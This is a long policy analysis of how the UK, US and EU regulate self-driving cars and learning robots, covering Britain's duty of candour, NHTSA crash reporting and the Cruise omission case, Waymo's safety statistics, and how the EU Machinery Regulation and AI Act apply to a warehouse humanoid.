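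Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, told the London Assembly's transport committee that he doubted operators' safety claims. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the committee remains unconvinced that the American results will carry over to London's streets. Cars with a good crash record can also still behave badly. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its motorways after incidents that included three cars driving into a construction zone, LBC reported in *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

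Self-driving cars could meet the first aim, matching careful drivers, without achieving the second, safer roads. The Department for Transport expects roads to become safer because self-driving cars would replace average drivers, who include distracted and drunk ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average drivers injure 100 people per billion miles and careful drivers injure 60. A fleet that exactly meets the standard would injure 60 people in a billion miles. If only half of those miles replaced ordinary driving, and the rest were former train journeys or empty cars looking for customers, the fleet would prevent 50 injuries and cause 60, so total injuries would rise by 10.

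Clinch and Chamberlayne, two lawyers at the firm Stewarts, argue in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that being "considerate around" pedestrians and disabled people sounds weaker than the general standard, and that vehicles should have to minimise risks rather than just seek to. They also regret that the draft leaves out cybersecurity and data monitoring, which the Department plans to deal with elsewhere. techUK sensibly wants the Department to publish a guide showing where.

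The draft also does not cover passengers' welfare, so a car could pass every test of its driving and still leave people stranded or in danger. The London Assembly Transport Committee found that the vehicles on trial in London are not accessible to wheelchair users, and it heard no convincing plan for helping a passenger who falls ill or is assaulted.

### Who answers for the car

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, including after software updates. The company must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. A public register lists the company, so a victim does not have to work out whether the carmaker, the software developer or the sensor supplier is responsible.

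If the car has no user in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and respond to problems, such as the car stopping across a tram line. Running a driverless vehicle without an authorised system or licensed oversight is an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

The minister must monitor the vehicles and publish a yearly report on how they perform against the safety principles. She can require police forces and councils to report incidents, so she doesn't have to rely only on information from companies. Under the Act, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were driving. After a single infraction, she can order the company to change something, compensate road users or pay a penalty. Regulations may link the penalty to the company's turnover.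 She can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion while she investigates.

### The duty to tell the truth about safety

All of this relies on information from companies, and an American robotaxi company has already withheld information about a serious crash. The Act makes it a crime to give the minister false or misleading information that is relevant to safety. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. It is also a crime to fail to provide such information when a rule or formal notice requires it, or to destroy it to keep it from the minister. The rules on false and misleading information already apply while a company is seeking authorisation.

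Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The company can avoid conviction over false or missing information only by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and someone then dies or is seriously injured in an incident of that kind.

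A company cannot be imprisoned, so the Act also makes individuals liable. The minister can require the company to nominate someone responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the offence, that person is also guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consents to the offence or connives in it is guilty too. This should deter managers from leaving unfavourable test results out of an application.

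A company that says nothing commits an offence only if a rule or notice required it to provide the information, and ministers have not yet finished the detailed rules. Those rules should require companies to report every serious failure they find in testing, because a regulator cannot send a notice about a problem it does not know about.

### A collision in Leeds

Suppose the scheme is fully in force. A taxi with no user in charge turns left in Leeds on a wet evening, hits a man on a mobility scooter and breaks his hip.

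The taxi's insurer pays the man first. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer liable when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The man does not have to prove negligence, though his compensation may fall if he was partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whichever company was at fault, so the argument over sensors and software need not delay his payment. He does need evidence that the car was driving itself, which is in the car's data. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes insurers' access to this data as one of the main unresolved issues.

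In Germany, the man would claim against the taxi's keeper, the person or company that runs it on their own account. The German Road Traffic Act makes the keeper strictly liable for injuries arising from the vehicle's operation, whether a person or software was driving, except in cases of force majeure. Compulsory insurance covers the claim. German law also doubles the usual limit on compensation for personal injury, to €10 million, when an automated driving function caused the harm. In either country, he might also sue the manufacturer under product liability law.

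Three sets of officials may look into the collision. The police can seize the taxi, and the minister's regulatory staff must decide whether to impose sanctions. Special inspectors can separately investigate the cause, much as their counterparts do after air and rail accidents, but they must not give an opinion on blame or liability. They can demand the taxi's logs, search premises (normally with a warrant) and interview a witness before the police do. An engineer who isn't the target of the inquiry has less reason to hide a mistake, so the inspectors should learn more. But the protection is incomplete, because readers may be able to infer blame from the findings and ministers have yet to decide whether courts can use the reports.

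Suppose the inspectors find that the detector often missed mobility scooters in heavy rain. If the company had tested properly and did not know, there may be no prosecution. The passengers were not driving, and the minister would deal with the infraction through orders, penalties or a suspension. If the company had seen the same failure on a test track and left it out of its application, prosecutors could charge it with the offence that carries a 14-year maximum sentence, and could also charge the manager who approved the omission. If a vandal had interfered with the taxi's equipment, prosecutors could charge the vandal instead.

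The inspectors report to the minister and may publish safety information themselves. Other makers would learn about the detector from this information and could then check their own vehicles, but the inspectors cannot order them to. The minister could require every company to show that its vehicles detect mobility scooters in rain. She could also pass information to a foreign regulator that asked for it.

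The minister who authorised the taxi also appoints the inspectors and receives their report. This is a weak point in the arrangement, because a finding that she should never have authorised the taxi would embarrass her. Regulations should therefore require the report to be published by a fixed deadline, with commercial secrets removed.

### What is in force in late 2026

The rules on authorisation, the self-driving entity, candour and inspectors are not yet in force. Consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association. The government aims to have the full scheme in place in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. According to Mondaq's late-September article on the wider framework, the next consultation was expected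 imminently, but by October techUK expected it around the turn of the year, which leaves little room for further delay before the 2027 target.

Some smaller parts have taken effect. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its software. In July, the government laid regulations before Parliament to reserve terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised or listed vehicles (Department for Transport, *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles*, 2026).

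Companies can also apply for permits to carry passengers, with or without a safety driver. This route opened on 15 May, but no operator had completed its first stage in London by early September, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). A permit for London needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), which had not published its guidance when the London Assembly Transport Committee reported in October. The committee wants TfL itself to license these services. Waymo had hoped to launch in London by September 2026, but Auto Express now expects it in 2027.

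Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers on 3 September under ordinary minicab licences. A licensed driver sits at the wheel and remains legally responsible, so the cars do not travel autonomously as the Act defines it. Anthony Gold Solicitors doubts that the insurer's strict liability applies to them. An injured pedestrian may therefore have to prove negligence, which a pedestrian in Germany would not have to do.

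### What a household robot could borrow

Much of the British scheme could also apply to household robots. A law could require a named company with sound finances to remain responsible for each model through every update. It could make it a crime to mislead the regulator and appoint inspectors to investigate injuries without assigning blame. It could also reserve phrases such as "safe around children" for authorised robots.

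The driving standard is harder to copy. Examiners can rely on the Highway Code, decades of driving tests and broad agreement about what good driving looks like, but nobody has written an equivalent code for care in a person's bedroom. The closest equivalent to a careful driver is probably a careful and competent care worker. That standard would suit lifting and handling, which trainers already teach and assess, but it would be less useful for deciding whether to let an old woman stay in bed, because two good care workers might disagree.

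A robot law would have to list the acts it forbids, such as continuing to lift someone who has refused. Copying the rule on infractions would penalise a robot's maker whenever the robot did something that would be a crime for a person, but the rule assumes that nobody can prove anything about the imaginary driver's state of mind. That works for speeding, which needs no guilty intention. Assault needs intention or recklessness, so a copied rule would not cover a robot that got a woman out of bed against her will, even though this would seem to be a crime if a person did it.

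Household robots would also need a new insurance law, since people must insure cars but not robots. The British model would suit a home better than German keeper liability. The person a care robot is most likely to injure may be its keeper, and keeper liability would not compensate her because she would be claiming against herself. Under a rule like the 2018 Act, her insurer would pay, since the Act covers injuries to the insured person as well as to others.

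Household robots would be harder to monitor than cars, because a car drives past witnesses and cameras while a robot may be alone with someone who cannot describe what happened. The robot's recordings may show that person undressed, so the regulator could not simply demand all of them. Hospitals and visiting nurses could report suspicious injuries, as police and councils report incidents on the road, but they would rarely notice that a robot had ignored someone's wishes.

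Care homes would be a better place to start than private houses. They have staff who can watch and stop the robot, managers who keep records, and inspectors who already visit. The authorisation could specify the building and the tasks, and a regulator could learn from the first injuries and complaints before deciding what a robot may do in a home where nobody else is present.

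## Crash reporting and self-driving cars in the United States

In the United States, no federal official has to approve a car's driving software before the car goes on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, sets standards for parts such as brakes and mirrors, but none yet for automated driving. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) explains that a company may install a self-driving system in any car that meets the existing standards, provided it also follows state law. NHTSA can investigate a defect later and seek a recall, but it relies heavily on the companies to tell it when something has gone wrong.

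### Which crashes a company must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies named in its Standing General Order to report certain crashes. There were 106 of these companies by May 2026, including carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. Private owners do not have to report. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver keeps watch.

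The current version took effect in June 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except towing |
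| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, or with less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting it just because the software handed control to the driver at the last moment. A news report or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period, so the company can't wait until it has verified what happened. The fine for a late, incomplete or untruthful report can reach $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

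NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would most need these items to work out why the car crashed. Without them, a reader may learn that a car hit a cyclist at a junction, but not whether the company had designed the car to drive there.

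In early 2025, some people speculated that the new administration would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA kept it but made it easier to comply with. It extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five, and stopped asking companies for a monthly report when they had no crashes. If one company has reported a crash, others no longer have to report it unless they have different information. NHTSA also stopped collecting reports of minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the self-driving car and the damage is $1,000 or less.

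Most of these changes are sensible. The last one removes some useful evidence, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind by a driver who had no chance to stop. NHTSA accepts in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary. But it says that companies must still report the severe cases, and that minor ones are less likely to lead to an investigation.

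In the same May 2026 notice, NHTSA responded to public comments on the order. Commenters wanted it to collect data on mileage and near misses, and to have the reports independently verified. NHTSA rejected all of these requests and left the order unchanged, mainly because the additions would take companies more time. It estimates that reporting now takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. Across an expected 110 companies, that averages about 175 hours each, or roughly a month's work for one employee. This is a small burden for an industry that is testing an unproven technology on public roads, so NHTSA could reasonably ask for more.

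The order is also less secure than a regulation. A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect information like this. The last approval, given in March 2023, was for three years, so NHTSA applied in May 2026 to have it reinstated. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent rule, which was still on the government's agenda in July, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

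### What Cruise left out

The order's most serious test so far involved Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (about six metres), according to the prosecutors' account in Local News Matters (2024).

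The next day, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included what happened after the impact. Later that day it filed the written report that the order then required within 24 hours. That report did not mention the dragging, as NHTSA noted in its later settlement with the company. A second report, due ten days after the crash, also left it out. Cruise described the dragging only in an update the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

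California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued Cruise's driverless permits, said that at a meeting on 3 October Cruise had shown it the video only up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had meant to show officials the full video and let them judge it for themselves. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly, and the staff did not tell them about the dragging.

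If the law firm is right, this was less like a planned cover-up than the Department's account suggests, but that is still a poor excuse. Someone who knows that a car has dragged a woman along the street should say so when talking to the officials responsible for that car's permit.

California suspended the permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024). In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, while maintaining that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith. Two months later, it admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence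 A Federal Investigation*. It paid another $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which put the case on hold as long as Cruise met conditions such as cooperating with investigators and sending annual reports, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. A settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in self-driving cars, cost $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

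These penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the fines alone would hardly have deterred it. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer operate in its main market. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved Cruise's work into driver assistance for its own cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the collision and the omissions were probably not the only reasons.

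California could act within three weeks because it had issued a permit that it could suspend, whereas NHTSA had issued none. NHTSA now hopes that uniform federal requirements will replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. Companies reasonably complain about having to meet different rules in every state, but if Congress overrides state permits, it should give NHTSA an equivalent power to take unsafe cars off the road at once. Otherwise the next company in Cruise's position could keep its cars on the road while federal officials negotiated a settlement.

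The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report its mileage, the number of cars in operation, software updates and traffic citations, according to GM Authority (2024). NHTSA evidently found these figures useful for supervising a company it no longer trusted, but it has since declined to add mileage to the order for other companies.

### A voluntary programme that few companies wanted

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have given it far more information before cars went on the road. Participating companies would have an independent body assess their safety cases. NHTSA would review the results, set conditions and then receive reports regularly and after certain events. It planned to publish much of this material. Cars supervised by trained staff would enter at Step 1, and cars without them at Step 2. Companies whose vehicles did not meet all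 existing standards could also use the programme to apply for an exemption.

NHTSA said acceptance into the programme would mean that a company had followed documented engineering processes and had the resources to deal with safety problems, but not that its car was safe. It admitted that no test could yet establish this. The programme would therefore have audited the company's methods, with some continuing supervision.

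NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, citing a reassessment of the plan, the public comments and progress on other measures. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA had wanted to oversee a large share of self-driving operations, but the comments suggested that hardly anyone would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, thought the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits for most applicants. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and how much to leave to the states.

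The National Safety Council, a safety charity, thought the programme should be mandatory. That is a better response to low participation than abandoning the idea. A voluntary programme gives companies with strong evidence some reason to join but lets those with weak evidence stay out, so the regulator learns least about the cars it should worry about most. A mandatory programme would be harder to design, because assessors would need agreed criteria and NHTSA says the data for proper performance standards does not exist yet. But NHTSA could have required every company to submit a safety case and an independent opinion on it, without setting a pass mark.

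On 30 July 2026, NHTSA exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight safety standards, including those on brakes and mirrors, and allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. One condition lets NHTSA issue "operational authorizations" that it can widen as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). This looks much like prior approval, but the condition applies because the vehicle's hardware is unusual, so a company that put equally untested software into an ordinary car could avoid it.

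NHTSA is also paying for a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first national performance standards. A separate rulemaking listed by the Office of Management and Budget would seek public comment on how to assess self-driving systems and then identify objective, repeatable tests. Both are useful, but robotaxis will be carrying passengers for years before either effort produces a standard.

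### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes much more than the order requires, including its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rate. This is impossible for a company that reports only its crashes. Waymo's latest claim is that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers over 220 million miles. Its researchers have published the method behind this claim in an academic journal.

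Waymo must report a robotaxi's minor bumps, while human drivers often exchange phone numbers and never tell the police. Comparing all crashes would therefore make the robotaxis look worse than they are. Waymo instead compares crashes with particular outcomes, such as any reported injury, an inflated airbag or a suspected serious injury. It counts its own crashes from the reports it files under the order, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the areas where it operates.

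Police records miss some injuries too. Waymo's researchers correct for this using a federal estimate that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The correction is reasonable, but it raises the human rate by almost half and so improves Waymo's result. If the 82% figure includes it, leaving it out would reduce the difference to about 74% (1 − 0.18/0.68), which is still a large advantage for Waymo. Crashes in which an airbag deploys are a useful check because drivers are less likely to leave them unreported.

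In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published results in *Traffic Injury Prevention* for 56.7 million miles driven by the driverless cars of Waymo, where Kusano works. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths than expected for human drivers over the same distance, although there were so few such crashes that the exact percentage is uncertain. Peer reviewers could examine the method, but they had no independent record of every journey.

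Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence because the claimant decides whether to file one. In 2024, researchers at Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with Swiss Re's data on human drivers, which covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage, 88% fewer than the about 78 that human drivers would have had, and two for injuries, 92% fewer than the about 26 that human drivers would have had.

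With only two claims, chance could have made the result look too good. If the true average were 6.3 claims over that distance, Waymo would still have two or fewer about 5% of the time. Even that average would be less than a quarter of the number for human drivers. The researchers also compared Waymo with drivers of recent models, which have better brakes and more safety features than the average car. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

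The insurance study is based on liability claims, so it leaves out crashes after which nobody sought money from the driver or the company operating the car. Some claims are filed or change long after the crash, and both injury claims against Waymo were still open when the study came out. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because the claims data is private. Waymo helped write the study, so it is not an independent audit, though Swiss Re's participation makes it more credible than a company press release.

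Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, has long argued that the mileage is too low to show whether robotaxis kill fewer people. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or two to three in 220 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate could easily have one or five by chance. Koopman's objection doesn't affect the findings on injuries, which are strong enough to make it hard to argue for keeping Waymo off the road because of its average crash rate.

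### School buses and ambulances

Self-driving cars with a good average safety record can still repeat a particular dangerous mistake. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, which uses cameras on its buses to catch drivers who do this, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses illegally. Some of these happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them.

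Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to change the software again. Austin's schools reported further cases after that, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

The cars had not hit any of the children, so Waymo had no crash to report, and its published safety record did not suffer. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, has 80 injury crashes, and illegally passes 250 of the 5,000 stopped school buses it meets. Its crash rate is the same as if it had stopped for every bus. If it then hits one child, injury crashes rise to 81, a change too small to notice in the overall crash rate.

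On 8 July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. A patient may die because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, without anyone recording a collision.

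Waymo could presumably have found the school-bus fault in its own recordings, and may already have found part of it. Outsiders didn't have to wait for the company to tell them, because the school district had its own cameras. Other witnesses may not realise that a car is driving itself. In October 2026, NHTSA proposed standards for cyan lamps that would identify self-driving cars, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). The lamps would be optional, but making them compulsory would help a cyclist or firefighter report a fault to the right company.

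### What companies should have to share

Companies should have to report their mileage along with their crashes. If one company has 100 injury crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million, the second has five times the crash rate, but it looks safer when only the crash totals are published. Mileage should be broken down by city, type of road and whether a safety driver was present, because a mile on an easy motorway is less informative than a mile through central San Francisco.

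NHTSA objects that the order is an early-warning system and was never meant for comparing companies. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This is a fair defence of the current order, but a regulator that sees mileage only after becoming suspicious can miss a high crash rate. Companies already know how far their cars travel, so reporting a quarterly total would take very little work.

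To detect the problem with school buses, a company would have to count how often its cars met a stopped bus and how often they passed it, since mileage would not reveal it. NHTSA could require such counts for a short list of situations where a mistake is especially dangerous, including emergency scenes and children crossing. Requiring counts of near misses in general would be harder, since a company that defined them more broadly would appear more dangerous. For humanoid robots, the equivalent of mileage would be hours worked within reach of people, with separate counts of falls and failures to detect someone.

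Outside researchers also need enough access to check the companies' crash reports. Consumer Reports, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas were among those who raised concerns about the public data, including what companies may withhold and whether anyone can verify the rest. NHTSA acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa. A university team that could compare the reports with police files, insurance claims and a sample of vehicle logs would probably find such errors sooner. NHTSA is right that checking every report before accepting it would delay warnings, but researchers could check the reports afterwards.

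The companies mainly object that sharing more would reveal trade secrets. Some of their concerns are legitimate. A competitor could learn from detailed logs how the software makes decisions or where a company plans to expand, and a written account may describe a sensor that nobody else has. Passengers also have a right to keep their journeys private.

But few of the facts needed to judge safety are secrets of this kind. Waymo publishes its mileage and remains competitive. NHTSA notes that police already make most crash details widely available. The public should also know whether a car was within its operational design domain when it crashed, because if it was outside, people need to know why. NHTSA could publish a random code in place of each software version's name, so that researchers could see, for example, that eight crashes involved the same version without learning anything about how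 it works.

Approved researchers could study the more sensitive material in a secure facility, as they already do with tax and medical records. They could not take the logs away, and a reviewer would remove genuine secrets from their results before publication. The company should not be able to block a finding because it is embarrassing. Federal law currently prevents NHTSA from giving confidential business information even to state governments, so Congress may have to authorise this arrangement.

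Finally, leaving something out has to be riskier than disclosing it. A manager at Cruise concerned only with the company's interests might have expected an honest report to endanger the permit immediately, and an incomplete one to lead, perhaps, to a fine a year later. The order's maximum penalty is high enough to change that calculation, but Cruise's civil fine was only about 1% of the current maximum. NHTSA should seek much larger fines when a company omits an injury or something the car did to cause it, and Congress could make senior managers personally liable, as Britain plans to do through its duty of candour. A company that corrects an honest mistake within a few days should pay little or nothing, so that engineers who notice a missing fact have good reason to report it.

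## One robot under two European laws

Companies in both the European Union and the United States can put many machines into use without an official's approval. The EU's requirements for machinery cover a robot's software as well as its hardware, but American safety standards do not yet cover a car's driving software. Suppose a small company in Brno has developed a humanoid that carries boxes in warehouses. A machine-learning model detects people in its camera images, and the robot sits down when anyone comes too close.

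Two laws were meant to apply to that detector. The Machinery Regulation covers the whole robot, and the AI Act covers AI whose failure could hurt people. In July 2026, the EU removed machinery from most of the AI Act and gave the European Commission, its executive, until August 2028 to write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation.

### Requirements for a machine that may fall

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires the Brno company to assess the risks of both the intended use and any misuse it can readily predict. The company must design hazards out where it can, then add protective measures, and warn users only about the risks that remain, so it can't use a label telling people to keep away in place of a working detector.

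Some of the essential requirements are awkward for a dynamically stable robot. The robot must not drop anything it is holding. After a normal stop, it must cut the power to its motors, which would make a standing humanoid collapse. The company can instead use an "operational stop", which leaves the power on, provided the robot monitors and maintains the stop. The Regulation also does not require an emergency stop on machines where one would not reduce the risk.

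These provisions allow a robot to sit down before it switches off, but they don't specify how quickly or reliably it must do so. If the state of the art makes a safety objective unattainable, the manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible. The international standard for balancing robots is not due until 2028, so until then the manufacturer has a lot of freedom to decide how close that is.

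The Regulation has extra rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". These systems must not make the robot act outside its defined task and movement space. The company could define the space as certain aisles and have a separate safety controller stop the robot at the edge. The task is harder to enforce. Defining it as "Carry closed boxes from the racks to the packing table" rules out picking up a ladder, but a vision-language-action model may still command the robot to pick one up, so something else has to check the model's commands.

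Neither the robot nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. A detector that retrained itself every night on the day's images would probably break this rule unless the company could show that no new version was dangerous.

A few requirements go beyond physical safety. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people appropriately and tell its operators what it is going to do and why. Designers must also take into account the need to avoid letting the machine set the pace of work. This is a modest step towards value alignment, but it protects "operators". The Regulation defines them as people who run, move, clean or maintain the machine, so someone who packs boxes at the pace of a nearby robot may not count as one.

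### When an outside body must check the robot

Most manufacturers assess their own machines. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside assessment is compulsory for six categories, including vehicle lifts and safety components that use machine learning. Humanoids are not a separate category. The relevant one covers machinery with embedded, self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, but "in respect only of those systems", according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy.

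If the detector belongs in this category, the company can choose among three procedures. A notified body can examine a sample robot, after which the company ensures that the others match it. Alternatively, the notified body can approve and monitor the company's quality system, or examine every robot individually. Examining a sample would suit a company that makes many identical robots. Approving the quality system may be easier to combine with frequent updates, but it depends more on the company's own tests.

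The company then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, followed by the notified body's number. If the robot complies with the Regulation, EU countries may not block it over risks that the Regulation covers. The notified body's compulsory check covers only the detector, and the company may have assessed the robot's balance, hands and battery itself, so a buyer could easily misread the number as a sign that the notified body has checked the whole robot.

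The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. IBF Solutions reports complaints from industry that nobody has settled what the category covers. A narrow reading includes only systems that keep changing after sale, so the company could avoid an outside check by freezing the detector's weights. The Regulation's general principles support this reading, because they refer to hazards that arise from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour. A broad reading includes any safety function learned from data. This suits the rule's purpose better, since a frozen network's weights are no easier for an inspector to read than those of a network that is still learning.

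*Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* points out that different interpretations of the rules can lead companies to design their machines differently, because functional safety belongs to the deeper layers of a machine's architecture.

The same word also helps to determine whether the AI Act's high-risk rules are relevant. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, and if the product needs an outside assessment under one of the EU laws listed in the Act. Three versions of the Brno robot would probably have these results:

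| Version of the robot | Compulsory outside check? | High-risk AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector keeps learning after sale | Yes, for the detector | Yes |
| The detector learned before sale and is now frozen | Disputed | Depends on the outside check |
| A learned model controls walking, but all safety functions use conventional software | Probably not | Probably not |

The last version shows a gap in both laws. A learned walking model could make a 70-kilogram robot fall on somebody, but because the model controls walking and doesn't provide a protective function, the company would probably assess it without an outside assessor. The Commission can fill this gap by adding a category to the compulsory list. The criteria include a serious inherent risk combined with a lack of suitable standards or uncertain methods of assessing risk. Robots that balance seem to meet these criteria, and any EU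 country can trigger an assessment by raising a concern.

The warehouse also takes on the manufacturer's duties if it fits a heavier gripper that the company had not planned for and the robot then needs new measures to stay stable. The company's own planned updates do not count as substantial modifications. But if a notified body has approved a sample robot, the company has to tell that body about changes that may affect compliance.

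### What the Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation and took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for AI classified by its use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI classified as part of a product. The EU said it postponed the rules because standards were late and national authorities were unprepared.

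The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. Manufacturers of Section A products, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU has moved the protection to another law instead of dropping it. The Commission must amend the Machinery Regulation to reflect the high-risk requirements, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

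Under those requirements, the Brno company would have to manage the detector's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, document the design, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and make the detector accurate and secure. It would also need to have a quality management system, monitor its robots after sale, and report serious incidents. The rules on data are especially important for a detector, because one trained only on images of standing adults may miss a worker kneeling beside a pallet.

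However, the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over leaves out AI suppliers' duty to give manufacturers the information and technical access they need to comply. If the Brno company bought its model from a much larger firm, it would have to negotiate for these. The list also leaves out users' duties, including an employer's duty to tell workers before introducing high-risk AI. The Commission must ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act, which gives it a good reason to include the suppliers' duty.

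Testing for bias has become harder too. The Omnibus lets makers of high-risk AI process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. But the article that allows this is not among the few that apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The company may therefore have to rely on consenting volunteers when it tests whether its detector misses disabled people or people with darker skin.

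Some robots will still fall directly under the AI Act. If the humanoid also rated how fast people packed, its software could be classed as high-risk from December 2027. A robot that helps an old woman out of bed could also fall directly under the Act if it counted as a medical device, because medical devices remain in Section A. The Act's rules for medical devices apply from August 2028, which is also the Commission's deadline for machinery. Patients would therefore have stronger legal protection than warehouse workers only if the Commission missed that deadline.

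The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception matters for robots because software that plans an efficient route can also steer the robot into someone.

### One year of records or six months

The two laws originally set different periods for keeping records. The Machinery Regulation requires data on the safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems to be available for one year after collection. The AI Act requires the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically to be kept for at least six months. A company could always satisfy both laws by keeping everything for a year, so the difference was only an inconvenience.

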